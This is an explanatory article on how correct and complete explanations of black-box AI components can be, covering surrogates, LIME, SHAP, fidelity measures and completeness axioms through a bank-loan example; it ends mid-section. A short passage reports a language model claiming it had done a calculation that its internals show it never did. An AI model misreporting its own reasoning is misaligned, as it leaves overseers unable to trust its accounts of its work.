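# How correct and how complete can explanations of black-box AI components be?

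## What it means to explain a learned component

A learned component is a part of a computer system that acquired its behaviour from examples rather than following steps that someone wrote down. Its makers chose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusted those numbers until the outputs were close enough to the ones the makers wanted. Spam filters and the language models behind chatbots work this way. To explain such a component is to describe how it behaves or computes, for someone who wants to understand or use it.

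The field that studies such explanations is called explainable AI (XAI). *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) traces a first wave of this research to the expert systems of more than thirty years earlier, which reasoned with rules written by people. Printing the rules an expert system had applied was a decent start on an explanation, but a neural network has no such rules to print.

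Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide who gets a loan. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The first layer receives the applicant's income, debts, years in the present job, missed payments, other open loans and age. The last layer produces a score for the risk that the applicant will not repay, and the bank refuses the loan if the score is too high. The weights come from training on old loans, some repaid and some not.

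The network in the example decides alone, so the difficulty of explaining a decision lies entirely in the network. In interviews for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), however, banks reported that they use AI alongside traditional business-rule systems, and that fixed lending standards account for most refusals of consumer loans.

### Open to view and still opaque

The bank's engineers can read every weight in the network but still cannot tell from them why the network refused a particular applicant.

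It is easy to explain why ordinary software does what it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip because a person programmed it to. He contrasts this with language models, which his colleague Chris Olah describes as "grown more than they are built". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes the same point, that the company designs the rules of training but nobody designs the specific behaviours that emerge from it.

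Learned components are hard to explain partly because a single neuron seldom means much by itself. In a normal language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to serve several functions at once. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's account, describes a suspected cause called superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to overlap. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet. A letter rarely means anything alone, and nobody knows how the neurons fit together.

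These descriptions concern models with billions of weights, but small networks can also be hard to interpret. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) rates the internal parameters of a credit approval system as complicated to interpret, even though the system runs on a simple neural network. In the usual design, every neuron in the first layer combines the applicant's income with debts and age, and every later layer mixes these combinations again.

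For the purposes of explanation, a black box is a component whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot follow how it turns one into the other, even when they can see every parameter. Some companies also keep their models secret, but publishing the weights would not remove this kind of opacity.

### Kinds of explanation

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of more than three hundred papers, sorts explanations into fourteen types by form. The main differences are easiest to see using one refused applicant as an example.

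A feature attribution gives each input a score for its part in the output. For this applicant, it might show that missed payments counted strongly towards refusal, debts counted less strongly towards it, and income counted against it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names LIME and SHAP as well-known methods. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs the network on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, whose weights become the scores. When the input is a picture, the scores usually appear as a heatmap on top of it.

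A rule states a condition and an outcome. For example, if the applicant has missed a payment in the past year and has other loans open, the network refuses the loan. The rule is meant to hold for everyone who meets the condition, and it gives no information about anyone else.

A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate the network and shown in its place. The bank could run the network on old applications, record the outputs, and train a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) to reproduce them, without using data on whether the borrowers repaid. Anyone can follow the tree from top to bottom, but the network may reach its outputs in a different way.

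A counterfactual states what would have to change for the output to be different, for example that the network would have approved a loan application if the customer had one fewer loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It needs no access to the weights, since trying out altered applications is enough. They wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one next time. Not every counterfactual helps with the last of these. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) points out that a bank customer can act on a statement about the number of active loans, by paying one off, but not on a statement about age.

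LIME, the surrogate and the counterfactual all rely on feeding in applications and recording the answers, whereas a circuit is found by looking inside the network. It is a subset of the network's parts that, according to whoever found it, carries out a particular behaviour. OpenAI describes a small one in a model trained on Python, a programming language in which a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A few parts of the network detect the opening mark and its kind, and a later step copies the kind to the end of the text. In the loan network, a circuit might be a handful of neurons that raise the risk score when debts are high relative to income.

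Language models add another form of explanation, because they can write out reasons for their own answers. The loan network only produces a score, but if the bank gave the application to a language model, it could ask for a decision with reasons and get a fluent paragraph back. That paragraph is another output of the model and does not necessarily describe how the model reached the decision. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which a model wrote that it had done a calculation, but Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, said that the company's tools for looking inside the model showed "no evidence at all of this having occurred". OpenAI finds that the working its reasoning models write before answering is informative about behaviour such as deception, but regards full reliance on it as brittle.

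### One decision or the whole network

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the decision to refuse one applicant, while a global explanation accounts for the whole component. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* denotes a local explanation as *e*(*f*(*x*)) and a global one as *e*(*f*), where *f* is the component, *x* is one input and *e* is the method that produces explanations. Sokol and Flach add a level between local and global for explanations of a cohort, a subgroup such as self-employed applicants.

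Most forms of explanation tend to have a particular scope. Counterfactuals and LIME's scores are local, while the rule about missed payments covers a cohort. A decision tree that stands in for the entire network is global, but a surrogate can also be local. LIME's weighted sum, for example, is a surrogate that holds only near a single application.

People tend to apply local explanations to cases they don't cover. Suppose the applicant's brother, who has also missed a payment, reads her refusal letter and concludes that the bank will refuse him too. He may be wrong, because his income may be high enough to outweigh the missed payment. An explanation therefore needs a scope, meaning the inputs and the question it is meant to cover, and the letter's scope is only her application.

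### Who asks, and for what

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people with a stake in explanations into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The bank deploys the loan network, and four people connected to it have questions.

The applicant, as the affected party, wants to know why the bank refused her and what she could do to get a loan. Miller finds throughout research on everyday explanation that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, here a refusal rather than an approval, and that they rarely expect a complete cause. One or two causes are enough for the applicant, but she has to be able to use them. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of a refusal explained by the similarity of one person's credit score to another's.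 That explanation might help an engineer but is of little use to the applicant.

The user is the loan officer, who must decide whether to follow the network's recommendation and knows lending much better than neural networks. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which introduced a collection of explanation tools, proposes showing him earlier applicants who resembled the current applicant and got the same decision. A demonstration in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a later paper on the same tools, also shows whether those earlier applicants repaid their loans.

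The engineer who develops the network usually needs a global explanation rather than an explanation of a single decision, because she has to find out whether the network works properly, and where it goes wrong, before the bank starts using it. She can understand a technical explanation.

The auditor checks, for a regulator or the bank, whether the network complies with the law and lending standards. He might ask whether age, or another input that stands in for it, drives refusals. According to Amodei, opacity is a legal obstacle to using AI in mortgage assessments, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain those decisions. An explanation that gives only the one or two causes that satisfy an applicant is least useful to an auditor, because it may omit the cause he is looking for.

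Experiments are needed to show whether explanations give these people what they want, but researchers have often skipped them. Langer and colleagues gathered more than a hundred publications that recommend explanations as a way to secure trust, fairness, legal compliance and other goals, and most of these publications only assert the benefit.

### Two ways to fail

An explanation is incorrect if it contains a false claim about the component, and incomplete if it leaves out something about the component that is relevant to the question.

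Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed the terms soundness and completeness from formal logic and linked them to the oath that witnesses swear in court. Soundness, or correctness, is "nothing but the truth", and completeness is "the whole truth".

An explanation can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a bank's letter attributes an applicant's refusal to her low income, when the network would have refused her at any income. That explanation is incorrect. If the letter instead cites her missed payments, which did count, but omits her age, which counted just as much, the explanation is correct but incomplete. Simplifying can cause either fault. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of both. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision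 tree loses some correctness, and explaining a model with 10,000 features by only the ten most informative ones loses some completeness.

An explanation is correct if it accurately describes how the network assessed the applicant, even if the assessment is wrong. For example, if the network rates a safe borrower as a bad risk for a poor reason, a correct explanation gives that reason.

Correctness and completeness both come in degrees, so a bank can set a target level for either. For correctness, it might require that a surrogate tree match the network's answer on at least 95 of every 100 applications. For completeness, it might require that its set of rules apply to nine applications in ten, or that each letter name every input that could have reversed the decision. Demanding the maximum of both would not help the bank, because the full list of the network's weights contains nothing false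 and omits nothing, yet nobody could follow it.

In an experiment, researchers can set such levels exactly. Baer and colleagues simulated a classifier of time series (curves of a quantity over time), so they knew which stretch of each curve decided its class. They could then draw heatmaps that overlapped the true stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Nobody has this knowledge for a real loan network. A bank that writes "95 per cent" into its requirements must also decide what to count and what to compare the explanation with.

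## What makes an explanation correct

Suppose the bank explains its network with a small decision tree that matches the network's decisions on 95 per cent of old applications. A loan officer who studies the tree may conclude that the network will decide new applications as the tree does, that it relies on the same inputs, and that it combines them in the same way. These are separate claims about the network's outputs, features and computation, and the 95 per cent agreement is evidence only about the outputs.

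### Same outputs, different features

Courts in the United States use a commercial tool called COMPAS in parole and bail decisions to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret. The news organisation ProPublica collected the COMPAS scores, ages, criminal histories, gender and race of thousands of people, and fitted a linear model that approximated the scores as a weighted sum of the other data. The weight on race was significantly different from zero, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history.

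Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this does not follow. Most models of recidivism (reoffending) use age and criminal history but not race, though both are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate that predicts arrest because a person is black can therefore match such a model's outputs fairly well while using a feature that the model never receives. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, argue that the linear model probably went wrong in how it handled age. COMPAS seems to depend on age along a curve, but a linear model can only fit a straight line, which is too high at some ages and too low at others. Because race is correlated with age, including race in the model can compensate for part of this error. They report that once they account for the curve, they find no evidence for ProPublica's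 claim using machine learning.

COMPAS may still produce higher scores for black defendants, for instance through their criminal records. Because the formula is secret, nobody outside the company can be sure which inputs it uses. ProPublica's surrogate could not show which ones it uses, however closely it matched the scores.

LIME, which fits its weighted sum to altered copies of one input, has the same weakness. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) used LIME to explain 250 predictions about people in US census data several times, changing how LIME drew the copies. The weights changed without a comparable change in the weighted sum's agreement with the model on fresh copies. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) likewise found that LIME's fit stayed essentially constant across conditions in which its scores shifted. A user reads the scores but cannot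 use the fit to choose between two versions of them.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, measure "decision fidelity" and "explanation fidelity" separately. Decision fidelity is high if someone could work out the decision from the input and the explanation. Explanation fidelity is high if the scores the explanation gives to the inputs match those of a trusted reference method. Imagine a dishonest bank that doubles the score for income and halves the score for age in every letter explaining a decision. A program that sees enough letters can learn to undo the distortion and recover every decision, so decision fidelity is perfect even though the scores are badly wrong.

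An explanation can identify the right features without describing what the network computes from them. Rudin shows two heatmaps of one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. They look essentially the same. Both may mark the pixels that matter without showing what the network does with them. In the loan network, it may be true that income and debts decided a case, but this could be true whether the network subtracts debts from income or divides debts by income. Those two networks would treat a rich applicant with large debts differently.

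### Convincing, and right about borrowers

Asking people whether an explanation makes sense does not test its correctness, because plausibility depends on what they already believe. A loan officer would find missed payments a convincing reason for refusing a loan even if the network had ignored them. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, imagine a hospital where a language model misdiagnoses a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The explanation of the woman's diagnosis exposes the error, and her doctor catches it. The explanation of the man's diagnosis wrongly stresses medically relevant symptoms, and his doctor trusts the diagnosis because the explanation looks sensible.

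A correct explanation can also be a poor guide to the world, since a good surrogate copies the model's mistakes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained surrogates to imitate neural networks that predict quantities. Several surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real quantity worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The network's advantage over a simple model came from a small part of its behaviour, which a surrogate could miss with little loss of fidelity. If the bank's tree shows refusals rising with the number of past jobs, the bank has learned something about its network, but it would need to check its loan records to find out whether people who have had many jobs are less likely to repay.

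### Counting agreement

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, give the usual definition of fidelity for yes-or-no decisions. For a component *f*, a surrogate *g* and *N* test inputs,

fidelity = (number of test inputs *x* for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N*

When the outputs are scores, exact matches are rare, so researchers measure distance instead. Burger averages the squared difference between the two probabilities, so zero means perfect agreement. *ExplainReduce* (2025) calls such a distance "fidelity" and notes that, paradoxically, lower fidelity is then better. A reported fidelity of 0.05 could therefore describe an excellent surrogate or a useless one, depending on the definition.

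High agreement may also be trivial. If the network refuses 5 per cent of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has 95 per cent fidelity but is wrong about all the refusals, which are the decisions people most want explained. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report a real case in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They adjusted a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, so that its predicted pass rates hardly differed between racial groups. The adjusted model predicted a pass for over 99 per cent of students, so a surrogate could match it almost perfectly by never predicting failure.

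One remedy, which the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists for such lopsided data, is to calculate fidelity separately for each class, here approvals and refusals. Burger instead compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor *r*, such as one that always gives the same average probability:

skill = 1 − (disagreement of *g* with *f*) ÷ (disagreement of *r* with *f*)

A skill of one means perfect agreement, and zero means that the surrogate does no better than the reference.

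### Average agreement and the case at hand

An average error does not show where the errors fall. Burger trained a neural network on artificial data with two features and picked 50 points at which it was almost undecided. Around each point, he fitted a simple surrogate to 3,000 random nearby inputs and tested it on 4,500 others. The mean squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094 close to the point, where the explanation was supposed to apply. The latter corresponds to a typical gap of about 33 percentage points between the surrogate's probability and the network's. Skill was also lower close to the point, at 0.258 compared with 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood. Only about 4 per cent of inputs drawn in this way land so close to the centre, so they barely affect the average.

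Agreement on a test input should not count if the input describes a person who cannot exist. When Burger added random noise to copies of records in the census data, about 73 per cent of the altered copies broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain cannot be negative.

An applicant who reads an explanation cares about cases like her own. In an example from *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026), a lender explains a loan approval by the applicant's income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30 per cent of income. The model refuses 2 per cent of all applicants who meet both conditions. This 2 per cent is an error rate for the people the explanation describes, whereas ordinary fidelity is an average over everyone in the test set.

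For explanations that are weighted sums of yes-or-no features and reproduce the explained output exactly, Koriche and colleagues prove that the error among matching cases is at most (1 + *e*^−σ)^*k* times the average error. Here *k* is the number of features in the explanation, and σ measures how tightly the test inputs cluster around the explained case. With two features and test inputs spread evenly over all combinations (σ = 0), the factor is four, so an average error of 5 per cent allows an error of up to 20 per cent among matching cases. With two features and σ = 3, the factor is about 1.1.

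A worst-case standard is stricter still because it allows no exceptions. In the loan example, an explanation might need six conditions to guarantee approval for every applicant who meets them. Fidelity for the group of applicants where it is lowest is a standard between the average and the single worst case, and one that a bank can actually check.

### Gaps between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, subtracting the fidelity for the worst-served group from the overall fidelity. The largest gap was 21.4 percentage points, for LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted bar results, with students grouped by race. Overall fidelity was above 85 per cent throughout, so a high overall figure did not rule out a large gap.

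The gap varied widely between datasets. Measured the same way, again with LIME and a neural network, it was below one point in the intensive-care and reoffending data and 6.9 points in the income data, where fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points. SHAP showed no gap when it used every feature, but it divides each output among the features so that the shares add up to it exactly, so it would match the outputs for every group even if it had assigned the shares wrongly. Retraining LIME to focus on its own mistakes narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, while giving each group equal weight in training did little to narrow them for decision trees.

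Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later looked for causes in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, using simulated data in which they could vary one property at a time. Having few examples of a group made little difference. The gap between groups reached 27.6 points when the same input affected the outcome differently in each group. When group membership itself changed the outcome, gaps were smaller if the model was given group membership as an input. On the real income data, the gap for neural networks was about 7 to 8 points, and men had the worse explanations.

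Dhaini and colleagues extended the question to language models, using six attribution methods and seven measures of explanation quality, four of which assess correctness. Of 5,040 combinations of model, data, method and measure, 72 per cent showed a statistically significant difference between male and female inputs, and 55 per cent showed a considerable one. Differences remained common in models trained only on gender-balanced sentences, so biased training data cannot be the whole cause. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a different failing, in which SHAP scores understate the influence of a protected attribute that the model still uses. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the quality of the reasons language models write varies with the demographic group concerned, though its measure of faithfulness is a rough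 proxy.

### Removing features

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still identify the wrong features. The most direct check is to remove the highest-scoring features and see whether the output changes. Dhaini and colleagues use two versions of this check. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the supposedly important words are removed from a text, and the drop should be large. Sufficiency tests whether the model gives the same answer from those words alone.

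Deleting words from a text, or the income from a loan application, produces an input unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change because the input is strange. Softer versions of the tests fade each word in proportion to its score instead of deleting it, and this choice affects the findings. On data about reoffending, tests that delete words found significant gender gaps in 63 per cent of runs, while those that fade them found such gaps in fewer than 40 per cent. On sentences about gender stereotypes, the figures were 71.5 per cent and under 20 per cent.

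Some models' scores barely change when features are removed. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removed up to 82 features in order of importance. For a neural network with LIME explanations, the fidelity score fell from 0.984 to 0.734, which the paper takes as a sign that LIME had ranked the features well. For XGBoost, a model that adds up many decision trees, the score stayed at about 0.62 throughout. A constant score cannot distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. A falling score is not enough either, because removing more and more features in almost any order would lower it, so the ranking has to do better than a random order.

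### Planting the answer

Researchers avoid these problems by designing test data so that they know the correct explanation in advance. Baer and colleagues did so with simulated curves, and Dhaini and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". A model that distinguishes the male version from the female one must be using those words, so a correct attribution must point to them.

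Planted answers can also test the measures themselves. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) cites earlier work in which several widely used fidelity measures gave wrong values even for transparent models whose workings were known. But a bank cannot plant an answer in a network it already uses. Success on a simple artificial problem shows that a method can find the right features, but not that it found them in the loan network.

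### Rebuilding the predictions

Selbæk and Hammer propose a test that needs no planted answer. They reason that if an explanation captures the part each feature plays, we should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it alone.

Selbæk and Hammer apply the idea to four methods. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets one feature to the same value for everyone in the data, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. Accumulated local effects (ALE) also give a curve for each feature, but build it from small steps, using only people whose values already lie near each step. SHAP and LIME give scores for individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the cases into 20 bins by the feature's value and average the scores in each bin to get a curve. To predict the output for a new person, they read each curve at that person's value and add up the readings,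 adjusting only by a constant that sets the average level. They then compare these predictions with the model's outputs on data they had set aside, using R², which is one for a perfect match, zero for a predictor no better than the average output, and negative for anything worse.

The study covers 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and 4 types of model. As a check, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the size of every effect but attaches it to the wrong feature values. The scores fell from 0.798 to −0.416 for SHAP and from 0.702 to −0.654 for PDP, so the test responds to the content of an explanation.

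The best method depends on whether the features are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up PDP curves summarizes the model as well as any method that treats each feature separately can. The sum misses interactions, as when debts matter more at low incomes. Consistent with the proof, SHAP scored slightly worse than PDP in all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. Real features are usually related, and PDP then evaluates the model on combinations that hardly occur, such as a tiny income with enormous debts. On the real data, SHAP beat PDP on 12 of 13 datasets, by 0.096 on average. ALE scored 0.713, too close to PDP to separate them, and LIME came last with 0.540. Much of LIME's deficit came from the scale of its curves. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves to fit, LIME rose to 0.762 and SHAP only to 0.823.

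One of their controls limits what a high score can prove. They drew curves by averaging the model's outputs at each value of a feature, without any explanation method. Once stretched to fit, these curves scored 0.781. PDP, ALE and SHAP scored slightly higher, and LIME slightly lower. Because the control curves show trends in the outputs, they would show a trend for race even in a model that used only age and criminal history. The rebuilding test is a demanding check on outputs, but ProPublica's surrogate might still have passed it.

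### Measures that prefer damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer also tested whether six measures could detect deliberately damaged explanations. They added increasing amounts of noise to the curves or shuffled them, then calculated the proportion of cases in which each measure rated the intact version higher. Random ratings would give a proportion of 0.5.

| Measure | Mild noise | Shuffled curves | Average over all damage |
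|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 0.932 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with average values and checks whether the output changes as the explanation's scores predict. It did as well as the new test, and Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that theirs is better. Infidelity makes a similar comparison after changing the inputs slightly, but it usually gave shuffled curves better scores than intact ones. Sparseness and complexity gave the damaged explanation a better score at every level of damage. They measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, and noise tends to raise the scores of some features relative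 to the rest. Neither was meant to measure correctness, but evaluation toolkits report them alongside measures that were, and a reader could easily mistake a better score for a better explanation.

Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the comparison is biased, because they damaged curves and their own test is based on curves. But this bias does not excuse a measure that scores a shuffled explanation above the original. Even the measures that performed acceptably agree only moderately. Across rankings of the four explanation methods on the same model and data, the rank correlation between the rebuilding test and faithfulness correlation averaged 0.452, where 1 means identical rankings. A bank might therefore choose a different explanation method depending on which measure it uses.

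### Is the black box worth explaining?

Rudin holds that for high-stakes decisions people should use a model they can read in the first place. Selbæk and Hammer's data are relevant because they also scored predictions against the real outcomes, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917. An additive model, readable as one curve per feature, reached 0.900 when trained directly on the outcomes, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer think the results lean towards keeping the black box and explaining it, because this preserves the extra accuracy and the explanation conveys nearly as much as the readable model would.

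The same numbers support Rudin at least as well. The black box outperforms the readable model by 0.017, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features, which none of their additive explanations can express. The explanations therefore omit the part of the black box that justifies using it over the readable model. Whether a gain of 0.017 justifies using the black box depends on the loans at stake and on whether applicants and auditors need to inspect the actual rule.

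### What "95 per cent correct" has to specify

The bank's requirement must first state which claim it concerns. A tree can match 95 per cent of decisions and a heatmap can overlap the decisive stretch of a curve by 95 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. If the bank wants assurance about features, it must name a removal test or a reference to compare with. Assurance about the computation requires evidence from inside the network, because agreement on outputs does not show how the network produced them.

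For outputs, the percentage of matches should be reported with the population it was measured on. Fidelity measured on last year's applicants may not hold once the bank starts lending to students, and fidelity measured on randomly altered applications may not hold for any real applicants. The percentage also needs a margin of error. If the bank checks 100 applications and finds 95 matches, the true figure could easily be four points higher or lower. With 10,000 applications, the margin is under half a point. Ozaki and colleagues offer a formal guarantee that fidelity is at least a chosen value, with a chosen level of confidence. Their proof assumes that some tree of the permitted kind matches the black box exactly, which is seldom a safe assumption for a complicated network. A fresh random sample of applications gives a margin of error without that assumption.

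A usable requirement might then be that, on 10,000 applications drawn at random from the past year, the tree must give the same decision as the network in at least 95 per cent of all cases, 90 per cent of refusals, and 93 per cent of cases in every age group. The bank should print these figures alongside the score of a rule that approves everyone. An auditor could check the figures in an afternoon, but could not tell from them whether the network uses age.

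## What makes an explanation complete

A surrogate tree that meets the bank's requirement may omit age even if the network uses it. The auditor would call it incomplete, but writers disagree about what a complete explanation must include. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainable AI, lists the lack of definitions as the field's main open challenge.

### Every applicant or every cause

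In one sense, a complete explanation applies to every input. For example, if one applicant in eight has both a recent missed payment and other open loans, a rule about such people covers 12.5 per cent of applicants. Sokol and Flach suggest measuring completeness by this share, because people want to apply what they learn from one case to similar ones. *Unifying VXAI* calls this property coverage and distinguishes it from fidelity. Researchers have paid little attention to coverage. Of the 41 kinds of measure in that review, 18 fully address fidelity and only two address coverage.

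In another sense, a complete explanation names every cause of an output. A decision tree covers all applicants because each follows a path through it, but the path for one refused applicant may include her debts and omit her age, even if her age contributed to the refusal. A letter listing every cause of her refusal would be complete in this sense, but it would explain only her case.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020) define this second sense precisely in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, for classifiers with yes-or-no features. A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever her other characteristics are, and dropping any member of the set would remove that guarantee. The complete reason is all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". Suppose the network refuses anyone with two missed payments, and also anyone whose debts exceed a year's income.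 If an applicant in both situations gets a letter that mentions only the missed payments, she may wait until they disappear from her record and apply again, but the bank will still refuse her if her debts remain above a year's income.

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. The complete reason can still be compact and quick to compute if the classifier is already in a suitable logical form, according to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), but the bank's network is not in such a form.

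### Scores that add up

For feature attributions, completeness usually means something narrower. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline, an input chosen for comparison, such as an all-black image. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, measures at each step how steeply the output changes with each feature, and adds up the resulting changes feature by feature. For a network *F*, an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, the method satisfies what they call the completeness axiom:

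sum of all the features' scores = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

If the applicant has a risk score of 70 and the baseline applicant has 30, the scores for her features must add up to 40.

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, obey the same rule. Computing them means switching the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output that each feature causes. The rule is called efficiency in game theory, where Shapley values come from, and local accuracy in work on SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the three names as referring to one property.

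Sundararajan and colleagues describe the axiom as a "sanity check" that the accounting is fairly comprehensive. They consider it useful when a model's output is used as a number, as in setting insurance premiums. The axiom also helps check the computation, because a program can take only a limited number of steps along the line, usually 20 to 300. They advise taking more if the scores do not add up. However, a correct total does not show how the features interacted.

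### An interaction hidden in the total

Suppose two networks score applicants as follows, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 45.

| Missed a payment | Other loans open | Score from network A | Score from network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 | 30 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 30 | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | 70 | 70 |

Network A raises the score only when both problems occur together, while network B adds 20 points for each. An applicant with both problems scores 70 either way. Her Shapley values average what each problem adds over both possible orders, starting from an applicant with neither. In network A, whichever problem comes first adds nothing and the second adds 40, so each averages 20. In network B, each adds 20 in either order. The bank would therefore send her the same explanation from both networks, 20 points for the missed payment and 20 for the other loans, which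 add up exactly to the 40-point difference between the two applicants.

She pays off the other loans and applies again. Network A now gives her 30 and the bank approves the loan, but network B gives her 50 and the bank refuses.

Network A is a scaled version of the function *x*₁ × *x*₂, an example from Sarpong and Commey. Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly for that function too. Sarpong and Commey then change the baseline. If we do the same here and compare the applicant with someone who has missed a payment but has no other loans, her other loans get all 40 points and her missed payment gets none. These scores also add up. Both sets of scores are valid, but they compare her with different baselines.

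Two methods can also satisfy the axiom and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives the full credit of 1 to the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input a half. The researchers think preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

Features can receive equal scores even when removing them changes the output by different amounts. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the three-feature function *X*₁ + 2*X*₂*X*₃, with independent features that average zero and an input where all three equal one. Each feature gets a score of 1, for a total of 3. Yet setting *X*₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting *X*₂ or *X*₃ to zero lowers it by 2. The paper instead gives *X*₂ and *X*₃ a joint score.

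One could also score every pair of features, so that in network A the pair would get all 40 points. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the usual axioms allow only one set of scores for single features, but no longer determine a unique set once interactions are scored too. Two established ways of choosing a set produce scores that do not add up to the output. Scoring interactions to describe more of what the network does can therefore make a method lose completeness in the adding-up sense.

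*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) requires an explanation to have both structural and compositional coverage. Structural coverage means accounting for every part of a model, and compositional coverage means accounting for every way the parts combine. The applicant's letter does not meet this requirement because it names both inputs that mattered but does not tell her that, in network A, they mattered only together.

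### Completeness in the sense of accuracy

The influential survey *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) uses "completeness" for most of what other writers call correctness. It defines the goal of completeness as describing how a system operates "in an accurate way", and counts an explanation as more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, so the term also includes coverage. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020) follows this usage and describes a trade-off between a "correct (complete)" explanation and a good one.

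The difference matters to anyone who writes requirements. If a bank asks a supplier for complete explanations, the supplier could deliver a high-fidelity surrogate that never mentions age and still meet Gilpin and colleagues' definition.

Gilpin and colleagues accept that a full list of a network's operations and parameters would be a perfectly complete explanation, but hard to interpret. ResNet, an image classification network, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify one image. Gilpin and colleagues therefore see a tradeoff between completeness and interpretability, and recommend judging an explanation method at many levels of detail instead of one.

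### An empty graph and a full copy

An explanation with no content is the opposite extreme from the full list of parameters. It is perfectly correct because it contains no false claims. *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) shows how such an explanation can pass a real test of correctness.

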